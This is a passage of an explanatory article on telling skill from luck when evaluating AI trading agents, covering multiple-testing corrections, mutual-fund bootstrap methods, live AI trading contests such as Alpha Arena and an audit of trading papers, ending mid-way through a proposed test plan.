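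Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* expresses such corrections as a "haircut", or a reduction in the Sharpe ratio. A ratio of 1 over ten years has a t-statistic of 3.16 and a p-value of 0.0016. Multiplying the p-value by 10 attempts gives 0.016, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.76. With 100 attempts, the ratio falls to 0.45.

Halbert White's *reality check*, published in 2000, allows for similar attempts without a separate estimate of their correlation. It starts from each attempt's daily lead over the reference portfolio:

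1. Find the highest average lead among the attempts.
2. Subtract each attempt's own average from its daily leads, so that none has an edge.
3. Build an artificial record from randomly chosen blocks of days, using the same days for every attempt.
4. Find the highest average lead in the artificial record, and repeat thousands of times.

The p-value is the share of artificial records whose best lead is at least as high as the real best lead. Near-copies of a strategy rise and fall together in these records, so adding them barely changes the p-value. But adding volatile strategies that lose heavily can hide a good one, because step 2 raises all of them to break-even. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement divides each lead by its standard error and no longer treats clearly bad strategies as breaking even.

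The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of splits of the data in which the best attempt in one half does no better than the median attempt in the other. To make the splits, the evaluator cuts the record into, say, 16 blocks and uses all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them for the first half. If no attempt has any skill, the probability should be around 50%.

Gencay's results show both the value and limits of this measure. In a search covering 39 exchange-traded funds, the probability was 80%, and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell, as expected, from 0.37 to −0.23 in later data. In the search with 102 attempts, the probability was only 1%, well below the 5% limit given in *Backtesting and Validation*, but that winner also did badly. It still ranked above most of the other attempts, but most of those lost money.

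### A holdout period, used once

A holdout is data that the developer sets aside before searching for a good agent. If the developer picks one agent without looking at the holdout and then tests it there once, the result counts as a single attempt, even if nobody knows how many versions came before. If the developer tests 20 versions on the holdout and reports the best, there is a 40% chance that at least one unskilled version has a t-statistic above 1.96. A developer who sees a poor holdout result, changes the prompt and tests there again has also made more than one attempt.

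*Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) uses a holdout to separate a model's skill at research from its skill at picking rules. Four models wrote and improved rules for ranking Chinese stocks, using market data from 2022 and 2023. For each run, a fixed procedure then chose a group of rules based only on their results in those years and scored them on 2024 and 2025. The procedure's choices averaged 48.4 points out of 100, compared with 35.9 for the models' own picks. The four models' rules looked about equally good in the first two years, but the models' average scores in the last two ranged from 26.2 to 74.7.

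These models date from 2026, so they may have learned about the holdout years in training, even though they were not given the holdout data. The holdout also becomes less reliable with each new entrant, because developers can adjust their models after seeing the published scores. A live test that starts after the developer has stopped changing the agent avoids both problems.

### SharpeBench

SharpeBench ranks an agent only if its result holds up after correcting for many attempts. Tiberiu Toca of General Liquidity announced the benchmark on June 22, 2026. According to its documentation, an agent must pass three checks to be ranked. Its Deflated Sharpe Ratio must be high enough given the number of agents tested, it must succeed in every combination of random seed and window, and its decision records must show a disciplined process. The benchmark reports raw return but doesn't rank by it.

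Toca contrasts requiring success on all k runs with the more common standard of at least one success in k, which a single lucky run can satisfy. Under the stricter standard, an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs has a 59% chance of passing with five runs and a 12% chance with 20, so a fair ranking needs the same number of runs for every agent. SharpeBench also offers a milder setting that requires only that no run ends in catastrophe.

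The number of agents on a leaderboard doesn't show how many versions each developer tried privately. SharpeBench publishes a count of attempts based on a declared list, so the count depends on honest declarations.

General Liquidity has a commercial interest in SharpeBench's success. It also makes SharpeArena, a trading environment whose documentation describes a "strategic bet" on "interface ownership". If developers build agents to SharpeArena's format, SharpeBench becomes the natural way to score them. The scoring code is public, so outsiders can check the calculations.

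### When a correction hides real skill

Strict corrections also reject good agents, especially when records are short. Suppose an agent has a true Sharpe ratio of 2 and a one-year record. It has a 64% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level if it is the only attempt, but the Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to about 10% if it is one of 100 attempts.

The Deflated Sharpe Ratio can be stricter still. Its pass mark of 0.95 requires the winner to beat the expected best result by another 1.64 standard errors. With 100 independent attempts whose spread comes only from luck, the winner needs a t-statistic of about 4.2, and the agent has a 1.5% chance of reaching it. If all 100 attempts were unskilled, at least one would pass only about 0.15% of the time, far below the 5% the pass mark seems to imply.

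Gencay repeated a smaller search five times, recording 18 attempts each time. All five searches settled on the same family of strategies. Each search's winner made between 26% and 33% in 2022–2025, but none was certified. Holding the stocks in equal amounts earned more, so investors lost little by ignoring these strategies. Still, Gencay stresses that failing to certify a strategy doesn't prove it has no edge.

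The best response to a promising but uncertified result is to test the winner alone in a fresh live period. For a true Sharpe ratio of 2, a single one-sided test reaches 80% power in about 18 months, compared with 4.3 years with a Bonferroni correction for 100 attempts. At the earlier running cost of $8,760 a year, 18 months of testing would cost about $13,000. By comparison, an investor who puts $10 million into an unskilled agent at a 2% annual fee would pay $200,000 a year.

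The evaluator should plan the live test around a lower Sharpe ratio than the backtest's, because picking the best attempt inflated the backtest's ratio. If the true ratio is only 1, the test takes over six years, and the model will be obsolete by then. The evaluator may then have to report the result as promising but unproven.

A low Deflated Sharpe Ratio shows only that luck could explain an agent's profit, so it is no reason to clear the agent in a safety test. The evaluator should run the best setup again and calculate the upper bound from the new runs alone.

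## Judging a whole field of entrants with mutual fund methods

The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is a test for the winner of a search. Someone choosing among hundreds of agents from different developers also wants to know how many are skilled, and which ones. Fund researchers use two tools for this. The *bootstrap* builds artificial records by drawing at random from real ones. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of lucky, unskilled entrants among those that pass a test for skill.

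Both tools compare real results with what luck would produce. Luck alone should spread the average returns of different funds by about one standard error, as the economist Cochrane explains. A wider spread means that some funds really are better than others. For alphas,

Observed variance = variance of true alphas + variance from luck

Differences in skill may widen the spread of estimated alphas only slightly. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) covers 3,156 US stock funds, whose estimated alphas had an average standard error of 0.28% a month. It puts the standard deviation of true alphas, before the funds' fees, at an estimated 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month. Luck alone would therefore give the estimated alphas a standard deviation of 0.28% a month, and adding skill would raise it to √(0.28² + 0.10²), or 0.30%.

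### Setting every alpha to zero

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, simulated a fund industry in which nobody has skill. The *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2006. Their bootstrap has six steps:

1. Fit a factor regression to each fund's monthly returns. Keep its alpha, t-statistic, exposures and leftover returns.
2. Draw months at random from the fund's own leftover returns, allowing repeats, until the artificial record is as long as the real one.
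3. Add what the fund's exposures earned, but leave out its alpha. The artificial fund now has the real fund's risks and no skill.
4. Fit the regression again. The new t-statistic differs from zero only through luck.
5. Do this for every fund and rank the t-statistics.
6. Repeat 1,000 times, then compare the real t-statistic at each rank with the 1,000 simulated ones.

The sample contained 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. By luck alone, nine of them should have had an alpha above 10% a year, but 29 did. So about 20 of the 29 appear to have had skill, though the count doesn't show which 20. Kosowski and colleagues concluded that luck was very unlikely to explain the alphas of the top tenth of funds.

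The mutual fund researchers simulated the results because standard formulas assume that alphas are normally distributed, and about half of the funds' alphas weren't. They also preferred to rank funds by t-statistic, because funds that take large risks crowd both the top and the bottom of a ranking by alpha. The same would happen with AI agents if some held one stock and others held fifty.

### Giving every fund the same months

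Step 2 draws separately for each fund, so one artificial fund's luck in a given month is independent of another's. Real funds hold many of the same stocks and are often lucky together, even after a factor regression. Fama and French therefore drew whole months. They subtracted each fund's alpha from its returns, picked 273 months at random from 1984 to 2006, and used the same months for every fund and every factor, repeating this 10,000 times.

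A field of agents without skill is more likely to look impressive when their luck is correlated. Suppose the agent at the 95th percentile of a field of 200 has a t-statistic of 2.0. If no agent has skill and their luck is independent, the 95th percentile is usually close to 1.64, and it reaches 2.0 in only about 1% of simulations. If the luck of each pair of agents has a correlation of 0.1, it reaches 2.0 in about 10% of simulations.

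The next table gives Fama and French's t-statistics from a four-factor regression.

| Percentile of funds | Average simulation without skill | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.01 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| 90th | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| 95th | 1.72 | 1.53 | 2.05 |
| 99th | 2.52 | 2.40 | 3.01 |

Before fees, the best funds did better than luck would predict, so some managers probably could pick stocks. After fees, even the fund at the 99th percentile did slightly worse than the simulated fund at the same percentile. Fama and French expected the top 3% of past winners to do about as well as a cheap index fund in the future.

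Their conclusion was more pessimistic than that of Kosowski and colleagues for three reasons, which they separated by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how often the real 95th percentile, after fees, was higher than the simulated one.

| Test | Simulations beaten |
|---|---|
| Separate draws for each fund, 1975–2002 | Over 99% |
| Same months for all funds | 82% |
| Same months, with Fama and French's rules for including funds | 68% |
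| The same test on 1984–2006 | 24% |

Kosowski and colleagues required five years of returns, which left out many funds that failed early. Fama and French required only eight months, once a fund had reached $5 million. But the largest drop came from studying a different period. Skilled managers may have become rarer or moved to hedge funds, and the older data may also be less reliable.

*New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2016) compared the two bootstraps on British funds. Separate draws for each fund again gave narrower intervals than draws that kept the correlation between funds.

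### How often each bootstrap is wrong

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) compares the reliability of the two tests on simulated funds whose skill was set in advance. One set of simulations was based on 186 funds with five years of returns.

When no fund had skill, the test with separate draws found skill too often. At the 5% significance level, its false positive rate was 8.5% for the best fund and 23.2% for the 90th percentile.

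The Fama–French test had the opposite fault and usually missed real skill. Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds an information ratio of 0.75, which gives an expected t-statistic of about 1.7 over five years. Even with a lenient 10% limit, the test detected skill among the funds at most 15% of the time.

Short records caused much of this weakness. A fund with 23 months of returns may appear in as few as 11 months of a random draw. With so little data, the regression sometimes produces a very large t-statistic by chance, which raises the threshold that real funds must exceed.

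Requiring 60 months of returns raised the best detection rate from 15% to 22.4% but brought back survivorship bias. Harvey and Liu's alternative keeps funds with as little as 12 months of returns and discards simulated t-statistics that would be implausible for a fund with that record. With either method, they find that the evidence for skill falls between what the two earlier studies found.

Their results also show that the percentile examined affects how often the test detects skill. When 10% of the funds had an information ratio of 1, the test detected skill 66.3% of the time at the 99th percentile but only 37.5% at the 90th. An evaluator is therefore more likely to detect a few good entrants among many mediocre ones by looking near the top.

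### Estimating the share without skill

The bootstraps test whether anyone in the field has skill. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) uses the p-values of all the funds to estimate how many have skill.

If a fund's true alpha is zero, its two-sided p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If its true alpha is far from zero, its p-value will usually be close to 0. Nearly all the p-values above some cutoff λ, such as 0.6, should therefore belong to zero-alpha funds. The estimated share of zero-alpha funds is

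π₀ = share of p-values above λ ÷ (1 − λ)

For example, if 30% of funds have p-values above 0.6, then π₀ is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. Suppose the evaluator now calls a positive alpha significant if its two-sided p-value is below γ. Half of the zero-alpha funds' false alarms are on the positive side, so

Share of lucky winners = π₀ × γ/2

With γ at 10%, lucky winners make up 0.75 × 0.05, or 3.75%, of all funds. If 5.6% of funds have significant positive alphas, subtracting the lucky winners leaves about 1.85% that are skilled. The false discovery rate is 3.75/5.6, or 67%. To count the skilled funds in the whole field, Barras and colleagues repeated the subtraction with a much larger γ, so that fewer skilled funds would miss the threshold.

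They applied this to 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006. After all costs, they estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha, a share not significantly different from zero. They called the negative-alpha funds "unskilled", meaning that the managers couldn't pick stocks well enough to cover their costs. Before fees, the share with positive alpha was 9.6%.

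In early 1990, 14.4% of funds had skill after costs. When Barras and colleagues treated each five-year stretch of a fund's record as a separate fund, 2.4% had skill, so some managers may have had an advantage that didn't last.

### When skilled funds look average

The formula for π₀ fails if many skilled funds have high p-values. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (2019), Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou argue that this is common because fund returns are noisy. In their simulations, the method classified 65% of funds with a true alpha of 2% or −2% a year as zero-alpha. The figure was 90% for alphas of 1%, and still 30% for alphas of 3.5% with records of realistic length.

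Adding more funds doesn't help tell skill from luck, because each new fund's record is just as noisy. It is like weighing more people on a faulty scale. Longer records do help, but slowly, and even 200 years of data might not be enough.

They also point out an inconsistency in the original results. Fees average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after fees, at least 75% should have positive alpha before fees. Yet the method estimates that share at only about 10%.

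Barras and colleagues replied that the bias depends heavily on the assumptions in the simulation. With other reasonable settings and data extended to 2018, they found that the method misclassified 32% of funds with a 2% alpha instead of 65%. They agreed that users should check the method against simulations of their own data, especially when records are short. Evaluators of AI agents therefore have little reason to rely on this defense, because the agents' records usually cover only weeks.

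### Two hundred agents, ten of them skilled

Suppose 200 agents enter and 10 have skill. The evaluator uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, which has 50% power to detect each skilled agent. On average, 5 of the 10 skilled agents pass, and so do 5% of the other 190, or 9.5. About two-thirds of the agents that pass are therefore lucky rather than skilled.

The total of 14.5 winners is also weak evidence that any agent has skill. If all 200 agents were unskilled, 10 would pass on average, and 15 or more would pass about 8% of the time.

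The p-value method does no better here. With these numbers, about 77 agents should have two-sided p-values above 0.6, which gives an estimate of 193 agents without skill. That estimate is close to the true 190, but its standard error is about 17 agents, which is too large to distinguish ten skilled agents from none.

A stricter threshold produces fewer but more reliable winners. The right half of the next table shows the results for a test four times as long.

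| One-sided limit | Skilled winners | Lucky winners | Share lucky | Skilled winners, 4× record | Share lucky, 4× record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 9.5 | 66% | 9.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 43% | 8.3 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 20% | 5.8 | 3% |

The evaluator can also derive the threshold from the data, using a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. To keep the false discovery rate at 20% or less among 200 agents, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.20 × 1/200 = 0.001, the second with 0.002, the third with 0.003 and so on. The evaluator finds the last p-value at or below its limit and counts that agent and every agent before it as winners. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0017, 0.0028, 0.0060 and 0.0110, and no later one is within its limit, the first three agents are winners.

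This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value of 0.001 or less from every agent to hold the chance of even one lucky winner to the same 20%. It suits an investor who spreads money over several agents and can tolerate a few without skill. Someone who will give all the money to one agent needs stronger evidence about that agent.

### Whether winners keep winning

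A persistence test ranks entrants by their results in one period and checks how they do in the next. Continued success suggests skill, unless another lasting factor explains it.

In 1997 Mark Carhart sorted US funds into ten groups by their return over the past year and followed each group. The winners tended to stay ahead, but momentum in the stocks they already held and differences in fees explained almost all of this persistence. The main exception was the worst group, whose poor results lasted longer than those factors could explain. An AI agent that always borrows to buy shares would likewise lead month after month while the market rose, even without skill.

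Later researchers disagree about whether the best funds' performance persists. Kosowski and colleagues repeated tests like Carhart's with a bootstrap and found significant persistence in the top tenth of funds. In the 2009 draft of their study, Fama and French found that persistence was temporary and largely disappeared after 1992.

S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly publishes a Persistence Scorecard for funds. Among other things, it counts how many funds in the top quarter by return stay there in each of the following years. If ranks were pure chance, 25% would stay for one more year and 0.4% for four more years in a row. Among 500 top-quarter funds, luck alone would produce about two with five top-quarter years in a row. Because the scorecard ranks by return, exposures that pay off repeatedly can also keep a fund near the top.

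Persistence tests can easily miss skill, because a short first period ranks entrants mostly by noise. The expected correlation between measured alphas in two periods is roughly the share of their variance that comes from true alpha. With Fama and French's estimates, that is about 0.12 for nine-year periods and 0.015 for one-year periods. Detecting a correlation of 0.12 with 80% power takes about 540 independent funds, and detecting 0.015 takes about 35,000.

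### Two fleets of trading agents

AI agents now trade in fields with as many entrants as the fund industry. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two fleets that their own laboratory built. Users created the agents, wrote their strategies and set sliders such as risk and trading frequency.

In the first fleet, 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All ran the model Qwen3-235B and chose among 12 memecoins, tokens that people trade mostly for fun or speculation. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Together, users withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the typical account did much worse than the fleet as a whole.

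Fees make skill harder to measure here, as they do with mutual funds. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that made ten round trips with its whole account would lose 37% of it even if prices never moved. These results therefore show that few agents could profit under those fees, but not how many could choose tokens better than chance. A fair test of skill would include each agent's alpha before and after the fee.

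The second fleet traded contracts that follow the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets. It ran from June to August 2026, with 91 to 117 agents active at a time. Most agents started with $10,000 of simulated money. By late July, the fleet had lost $217,000 with a standard fee, and it would have lost $148,000 without fees. The simulation left out some real trading costs, so live results would probably have been worse.

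Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their 353 completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. If the agents' trades were independent, their rate would have a standard error of 2.6 points. But Barton and colleagues found that treating trades as independent makes intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, because trades on the same day are affected by the same market movements. Multiplying the standard error by 2.5 gives 6.5 points, and the 9-point gap would then have a t-statistic of only 1.4.

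They also grouped the second fleet separately by trading style, prompt template and starting date. None of the 23 groups had a significantly positive result. The best gained an average of 0.23% per trade, with an interval from just below zero to 0.47%. The laboratory had earlier announced that certain groups were the only profitable ones, but withdrew those claims after checking which days each group had traded.

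Persistence was just as weak. The rank correlation between agents' results in two successive periods was 0.018, with a p-value of 0.93. Those figures imply a standard error of about 0.2, so this test could miss even a fairly strong correlation. Another version of the test gave 0.070, with an interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.16. That interval rules out strong persistence but not the 0.12 that Fama and French's estimates imply for funds over much longer periods.

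One group in the first fleet looks more promising. Among the 87 users who relied on the sliders and never used the chat, 41% made a profit. If their results were independent, that would be about six standard errors above the fleet's 16.2%. With a correlation of 0.1 between accounts, the 87 accounts are equivalent to only nine independent ones, and the gap shrinks to two standard errors. Barton and colleagues also singled out this group as the most profitable after seeing the results, which favors groups that were lucky. These users may simply have traded less and paid fewer fees.

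### Agents that share a model

Correlation is a much bigger problem for AI agents than for mutual funds. Barras and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.08 between funds' leftover returns, and 15% of fund pairs had no months of returns in common. They acknowledged that their method would fail if all funds made identical trades, because every fund would then have the same p-value.

Agents built on one model can come close to that. On March 1, 1,544 of the first fleet's agents bought the same token within an hour. This can happen even when agents don't communicate. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents from four model families $100,000 each in simulated money for seven trading days. Some could read each other's messages, while others worked alone. All 50 agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker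 TSMC, including the ten that worked alone. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second.

One shared bet can make a whole field of agents look skilled or unskilled. Only 35 of the 200 agents beat an S&P 500 fund, but the other 165 were not independent failures, because semiconductor stocks cost the agents about $112,000 and members of the same group tended to hold those stocks at the same time.

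In the earlier example, if the 190 unskilled agents' luck has a correlation of 0.3, an average of 9.5 still pass a test at the 5% level. But the typical number is about 5, and in one period out of 40 it is 47 or more. An evaluator who saw 47 winners and expected 9.5 would wrongly conclude that dozens of agents had skill. In Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou's simulations, realistic correlations between funds made estimates of the zero-alpha share about five times as variable.

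The bootstrap should therefore resample the same blocks of days for every agent, as White's reality check does. But the first fleet has only 21 days to draw from, and agents that joined late would have the short-record problem that Harvey and Liu identified.

Short records also make skilled agents hard to detect. Suppose 5% of the first fleet, or about 175 agents, had an information ratio of 2, which would be outstanding for a fund manager. After 21 days, their expected t-statistic would be only 0.48. About 21 of them would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, but so would an average of 166 unskilled agents, by luck. About 89% of the agents that passed would therefore have no skill.

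An evaluator can remove much of the shared luck by subtracting the average return of all agents on the same model over the same days. The remainder shows whether one user's strategy or settings worked better than another's. The subtraction also removes the model's own skill, so to measure that, the evaluator has to compare the agents' average return with that of a reference portfolio. If the correlation between agents' returns is 0.1, even the average of 3,505 agents is only about as precise as the average of ten independent ones.

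## A complete test plan, and two published results put through it

Readers can check many published profits with a few lines of arithmetic. Two contests make good examples because each ranked AI models after only a few weeks of live trading.

### Alpha Arena's first season

From October 18 to November 3, 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade six cryptocurrencies. They traded *perpetual futures*, contracts that let a trader bet on rising or falling prices with borrowed money, in this case up to 20 times the stake. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, all six received the same instructions, and the same prices and indicators every two or three minutes, but no news.

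Reports give the same balances for the two winners but different ones for the losers. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* imply different balances, which match the percentages in Sina. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* gives the standings three days before the contest ended.

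| Model | October 31 | Final, ForkLog | Final, Protos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $13,121 | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $14,764 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $8,835 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | $6,119 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,307 | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | $2,473 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

DeepSeek was leading on October 31 but lost 29% in the last three days, while Gemini gained at least 31% and GPT-5 at least 51%. Gemini and GPT-5 bet on falling prices much more often than most of the others, so the ranking may have depended largely on which way the market moved just before the deadline.

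The contest avoided several common errors. The models couldn't have memorised the outcomes, they paid real fees, and Nof1 reported all six results. But each model had only one official run, and Sina notes that there was no comparison with holding bitcoin.

### What volatility allows in 17 days

Nof1 warned during the season that early successes "may be the result of luck". The coins' volatility gives an idea of how much luck could affect returns. If a basket of the six coins has a volatility of 60% a year, its volatility over 17 days is 60% × √(17/365), or about 13%.

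Borrowing multiplies this figure. In an example that Nof1 published, Claude's account was worth $12,296, but it held $91,219 of positions, or 7.4 times its money, all betting that three coins would rise. A 13.5% fall in the three coins, close to one standard deviation over 17 days, would have wiped out the account unless Claude's automatic sell orders had closed the positions first.

The next table shows how often unskilled traders would match Qwen's 22.3% gain. It assumes constant leverage, no fees, and coins that neither gain nor lose on average.

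| Positions as a multiple of the account | Chance for one trader | At least one of six, independent | At least one of six, if three always bet on a rise and three on a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 28% | 11% |
| 2 | 18% | 70% | 36% |
| 3 | 24% | 80% | 48% |
| 5 | 26% | 84% | 53% |

Halving the assumed volatility has the same effect as halving the leverage. With positions worth at least twice the account, a winner like Qwen is therefore unsurprising even if no model has any skill. A 17-day test has 80% power only if the true Sharpe ratio is about 13. It would detect a true ratio of 2 only 6% of the time.

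### Ross's random traders

In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) checked this more directly by simulating traders that made random decisions in the same coins, with similar leverage and trading frequency. He did this around October 27, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model.

An unskilled trader chosen in advance would do this well 10% of the time, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard. If six unskilled traders had independent luck, at least one would do this well 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). For the best of six to meet the 5% standard, its result would have to arise in at most 0.85% of simulations of a single trader. The 47% is a rough estimate because the models' luck was probably correlated. Resampling the same hours of price data for all six would give a better estimate.

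October 27 was also the models' high point, which makes their results on that day look better than they would on a date fixed in advance. By the end, Ross judged that none of the models had done better than random. He based that on a chart of the simulated and actual profits rather than a formal test.

### Fees, trial runs and trading habits

Qwen paid $1,654 in trading fees and made a profit of $2,232 after them, so fees 2.3 times as high would have left almost no profit. The cost of running the model has not been subtracted from that profit. One call every two and a half minutes for 17 days is about 9,800 calls, which would cost about $196 at an assumed 2 cents each.

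The number of attempts is unknown. Nof1 revised the instructions many times before launch. In early trial runs, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 told them to take fewer, larger positions and let them borrow. Changes like these can favour some models over others. Nof1 also saw the ranking change from run to run, which is a strong reason to put little weight on the final order.

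The contest provides better evidence about the models' habits, because each model made thousands of decisions and some patterns also appeared in the trial runs. Gemini made the most trades in the official season, 238, while Claude made 38 and rarely bet on falling prices. These habits may still depend on the instructions, since small changes in wording affected how the models behaved.

### Season 1.5

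The next season ran for two weeks from November 20, 2025, with contracts that tracked US technology stocks. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four contests, or $320,000 in total. According to ForkLog, one contest was a baseline with news and memory, one stressed preserving capital, one let models see their rivals' results, and one required high leverage.

Six of the 32 accounts made money, and together the 32 lost about a third of their capital, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest where models could see their rivals. It averaged 12.1% over the four contests, so it averaged 4.6% in the other three. That is more encouraging than a gain in one account alone, but its four accounts traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks. A Grok 4.20 checkpoint later lost money in Prediction Arena.

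Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. All of them had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

Alpha Arena's Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to run a longer test and compare the results with those of buy-and-hold and simple momentum rules.

### HKU's Agentic Trader

In April 2026, HKU Business School in Hong Kong started a similar contest called Agentic Trader. Ten models each had $100,000 to trade currencies, precious metals and the S&P index on live prices, with the same tools and leverage settings. After six weeks, returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek, according to the school's press release, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). The school named Qwen the winner, but elsewhere in the release it credited Kimi K2.5 with the strongest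 return.

Luck could easily produce that 25-point range. The best and worst of ten independent results typically differ by about 3.1 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 8.1 points (25/3.1) over six weeks would be enough. That is a yearly volatility of 24%, which a trader could reach by borrowing to hold three times its money in a currency pair with a volatility of 8%.

At that volatility, the best of ten unskilled traders would gain about 12% on average, more than Qwen did. Qwen's gain would be significant as the best of ten only if its volatility was below about 11% a year. Its daily returns would show whether it was that low, and how much of the gain came from a steady bet on one currency or on gold.

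HKU Business School also concluded that models that are good at reasoning don't necessarily do best in markets. Six weeks of trading can hardly test this, though it may be true. If the models' true skill varies by 5 points a year, it varies by about 0.6 points over six weeks, while luck varies by 8.1 points over the same six weeks. Even a reasoning test that measured trading skill perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.07 with the trading results. For the same reason, finding no link between profit and the number of trades is weak evidence that trading more doesn't help.

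The school did warn that the six-week results are only a snapshot, not a definitive measure of long-term ability.

Different versions of Qwen came first in Alpha Arena's first season and in Agentic Trader, while DeepSeek went from second place to last. If the second contest had been pure luck among ten equally risky models, Qwen would have had a 10% chance of winning again.

### An audit of 91 papers

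Academic papers use longer tests than these contests, but many have similar gaps. Zhang audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which contained a trading test. Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions, the hypotheses and the analysis script before starting the audit.

- Among the 69 papers that stated the length of their test, the median was 12 months, and 18 tests lasted six months or less.
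- 51% of the 75 deducted no trading costs, 40% used a flat rate, and 9% estimated costs from data.
- In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training cutoff. All but one of those papers lacked an effective control for memory.
- 9% of the 75 corrected their results for the number of attempts. Another 23 papers reported a count, but 13 of those counts were repeat runs of one setup rather than different strategies.
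- Only five papers combined trading costs, a control for memory and a count of attempts.

Among the papers that gave a Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, the median ratio was 2.0. A 12-month test would detect a true ratio of 2.0 in an agent only about half the time, and a true ratio of 1 only 17% of the time.

Zhang expected reported Sharpe ratios to be higher in shorter tests and in tests without costs. Neither link was significant, but only 13 papers had usable figures, so the audit can't establish whether the links exist.

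The percentages come from one curated collection of papers, not a systematic search of the literature. Language models coded the papers. Each answer needed a supporting quotation, and a script checked that the quotation appeared in the paper. For 18 papers, a second coder agreed on 89% to 100% of the answers, depending on the question. Zhang sells research tools in this field and may benefit if readers distrust existing work. The data are published, so others can check the counts.

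Zhang proposes that every paper report at least six things. The table applies this minimum to the two contests.

| What to report | Alpha Arena, Season 1 | Agentic Trader press release |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates and number of assets | Yes | Only the starting month, the length and some of the assets |
| Main model, its training cutoff, and whether the test came later | Live test of named models | Live test of named models |
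| Trading costs, and the cost at which the profit disappears | Real fees, but no break-even cost | No |
| Number of strategies, prompts or settings tried | No | No |
| A statistic that corrects for that number | No | No |
| Comparison with a benchmark or suitable random choices | No | No |

The list covers the main problems of backtests but omits repeat runs, risk limits and agents that dropped out. The two plans below add all three.

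### A plan for a live trading test

This plan is for an evaluator who wants to know whether either of two agents can profit on a prediction market, where a test can finish in months. The costs and correlations in the plan are assumptions, and the evaluator should replace them with figures from a practice period.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent chooses contracts well enough to profit after trading costs |
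| Registered entrants | Two agents, each with a fixed model version, prompt and tools |
| Comparison | Zero profit after trading costs, plus 1,000 null runs that buy random contracts with similar subjects, prices and settlement dates |
| Smallest edge worth detecting | 4 cents per contract, after trading costs |
| Length | 1,800 bets per agent, at 15 a day for 120 days |
| Runs | One per agent, because repeat runs would bet on the same events |
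| Risk limits | $10,000 each, no borrowing, 50 contracts per bet, prices from 30 to 70 cents, settlement within seven days |
| Analysis | A one-sided test at 2.5% for each agent, treating related bets as a cluster |
| Stopping rule | O'Brien–Fleming checks after every 360 bets; stop early for a significant profit, or if the balance falls below $3,000 |

We assume each agent's model fees are $1 per bet, or 2 cents per contract. An edge of 4 cents per contract would cover those fees and leave a profit of 2 cents.

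The profit on a contract costing about 50 cents has a standard deviation of about 50 cents. The number of bets follows in three steps:

1. With independent events, each agent needs 7.85 × (50/4)² = 1,227 bets.
2. If bets come in groups of three related events with a correlation of 0.2, that rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, to 1,718.
3. The five checks add about 3%, for a total of 1,769, which the plan rounds up to 1,800.

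Detecting a 2-cent edge would take four times as many bets, or about 16 months at the same pace.

Model fees come to 2 × 1,800 × $1 = $3,600. If trading costs average 1.5 cents per contract, two unskilled agents would lose about $2,700 between them. Seventy-four hours of staff time at $50 an hour adds $3,700, for a total of about $10,000.

After 1,800 bets, the standard error of the average profit is about 1.4 cents per contract. The evaluator can write down the possible conclusions before the first bet:

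| Average profit per contract, after trading costs | What the evaluator may say |
|---|---|
| Above 2.8 cents | The agent had an edge in these markets during these four months |
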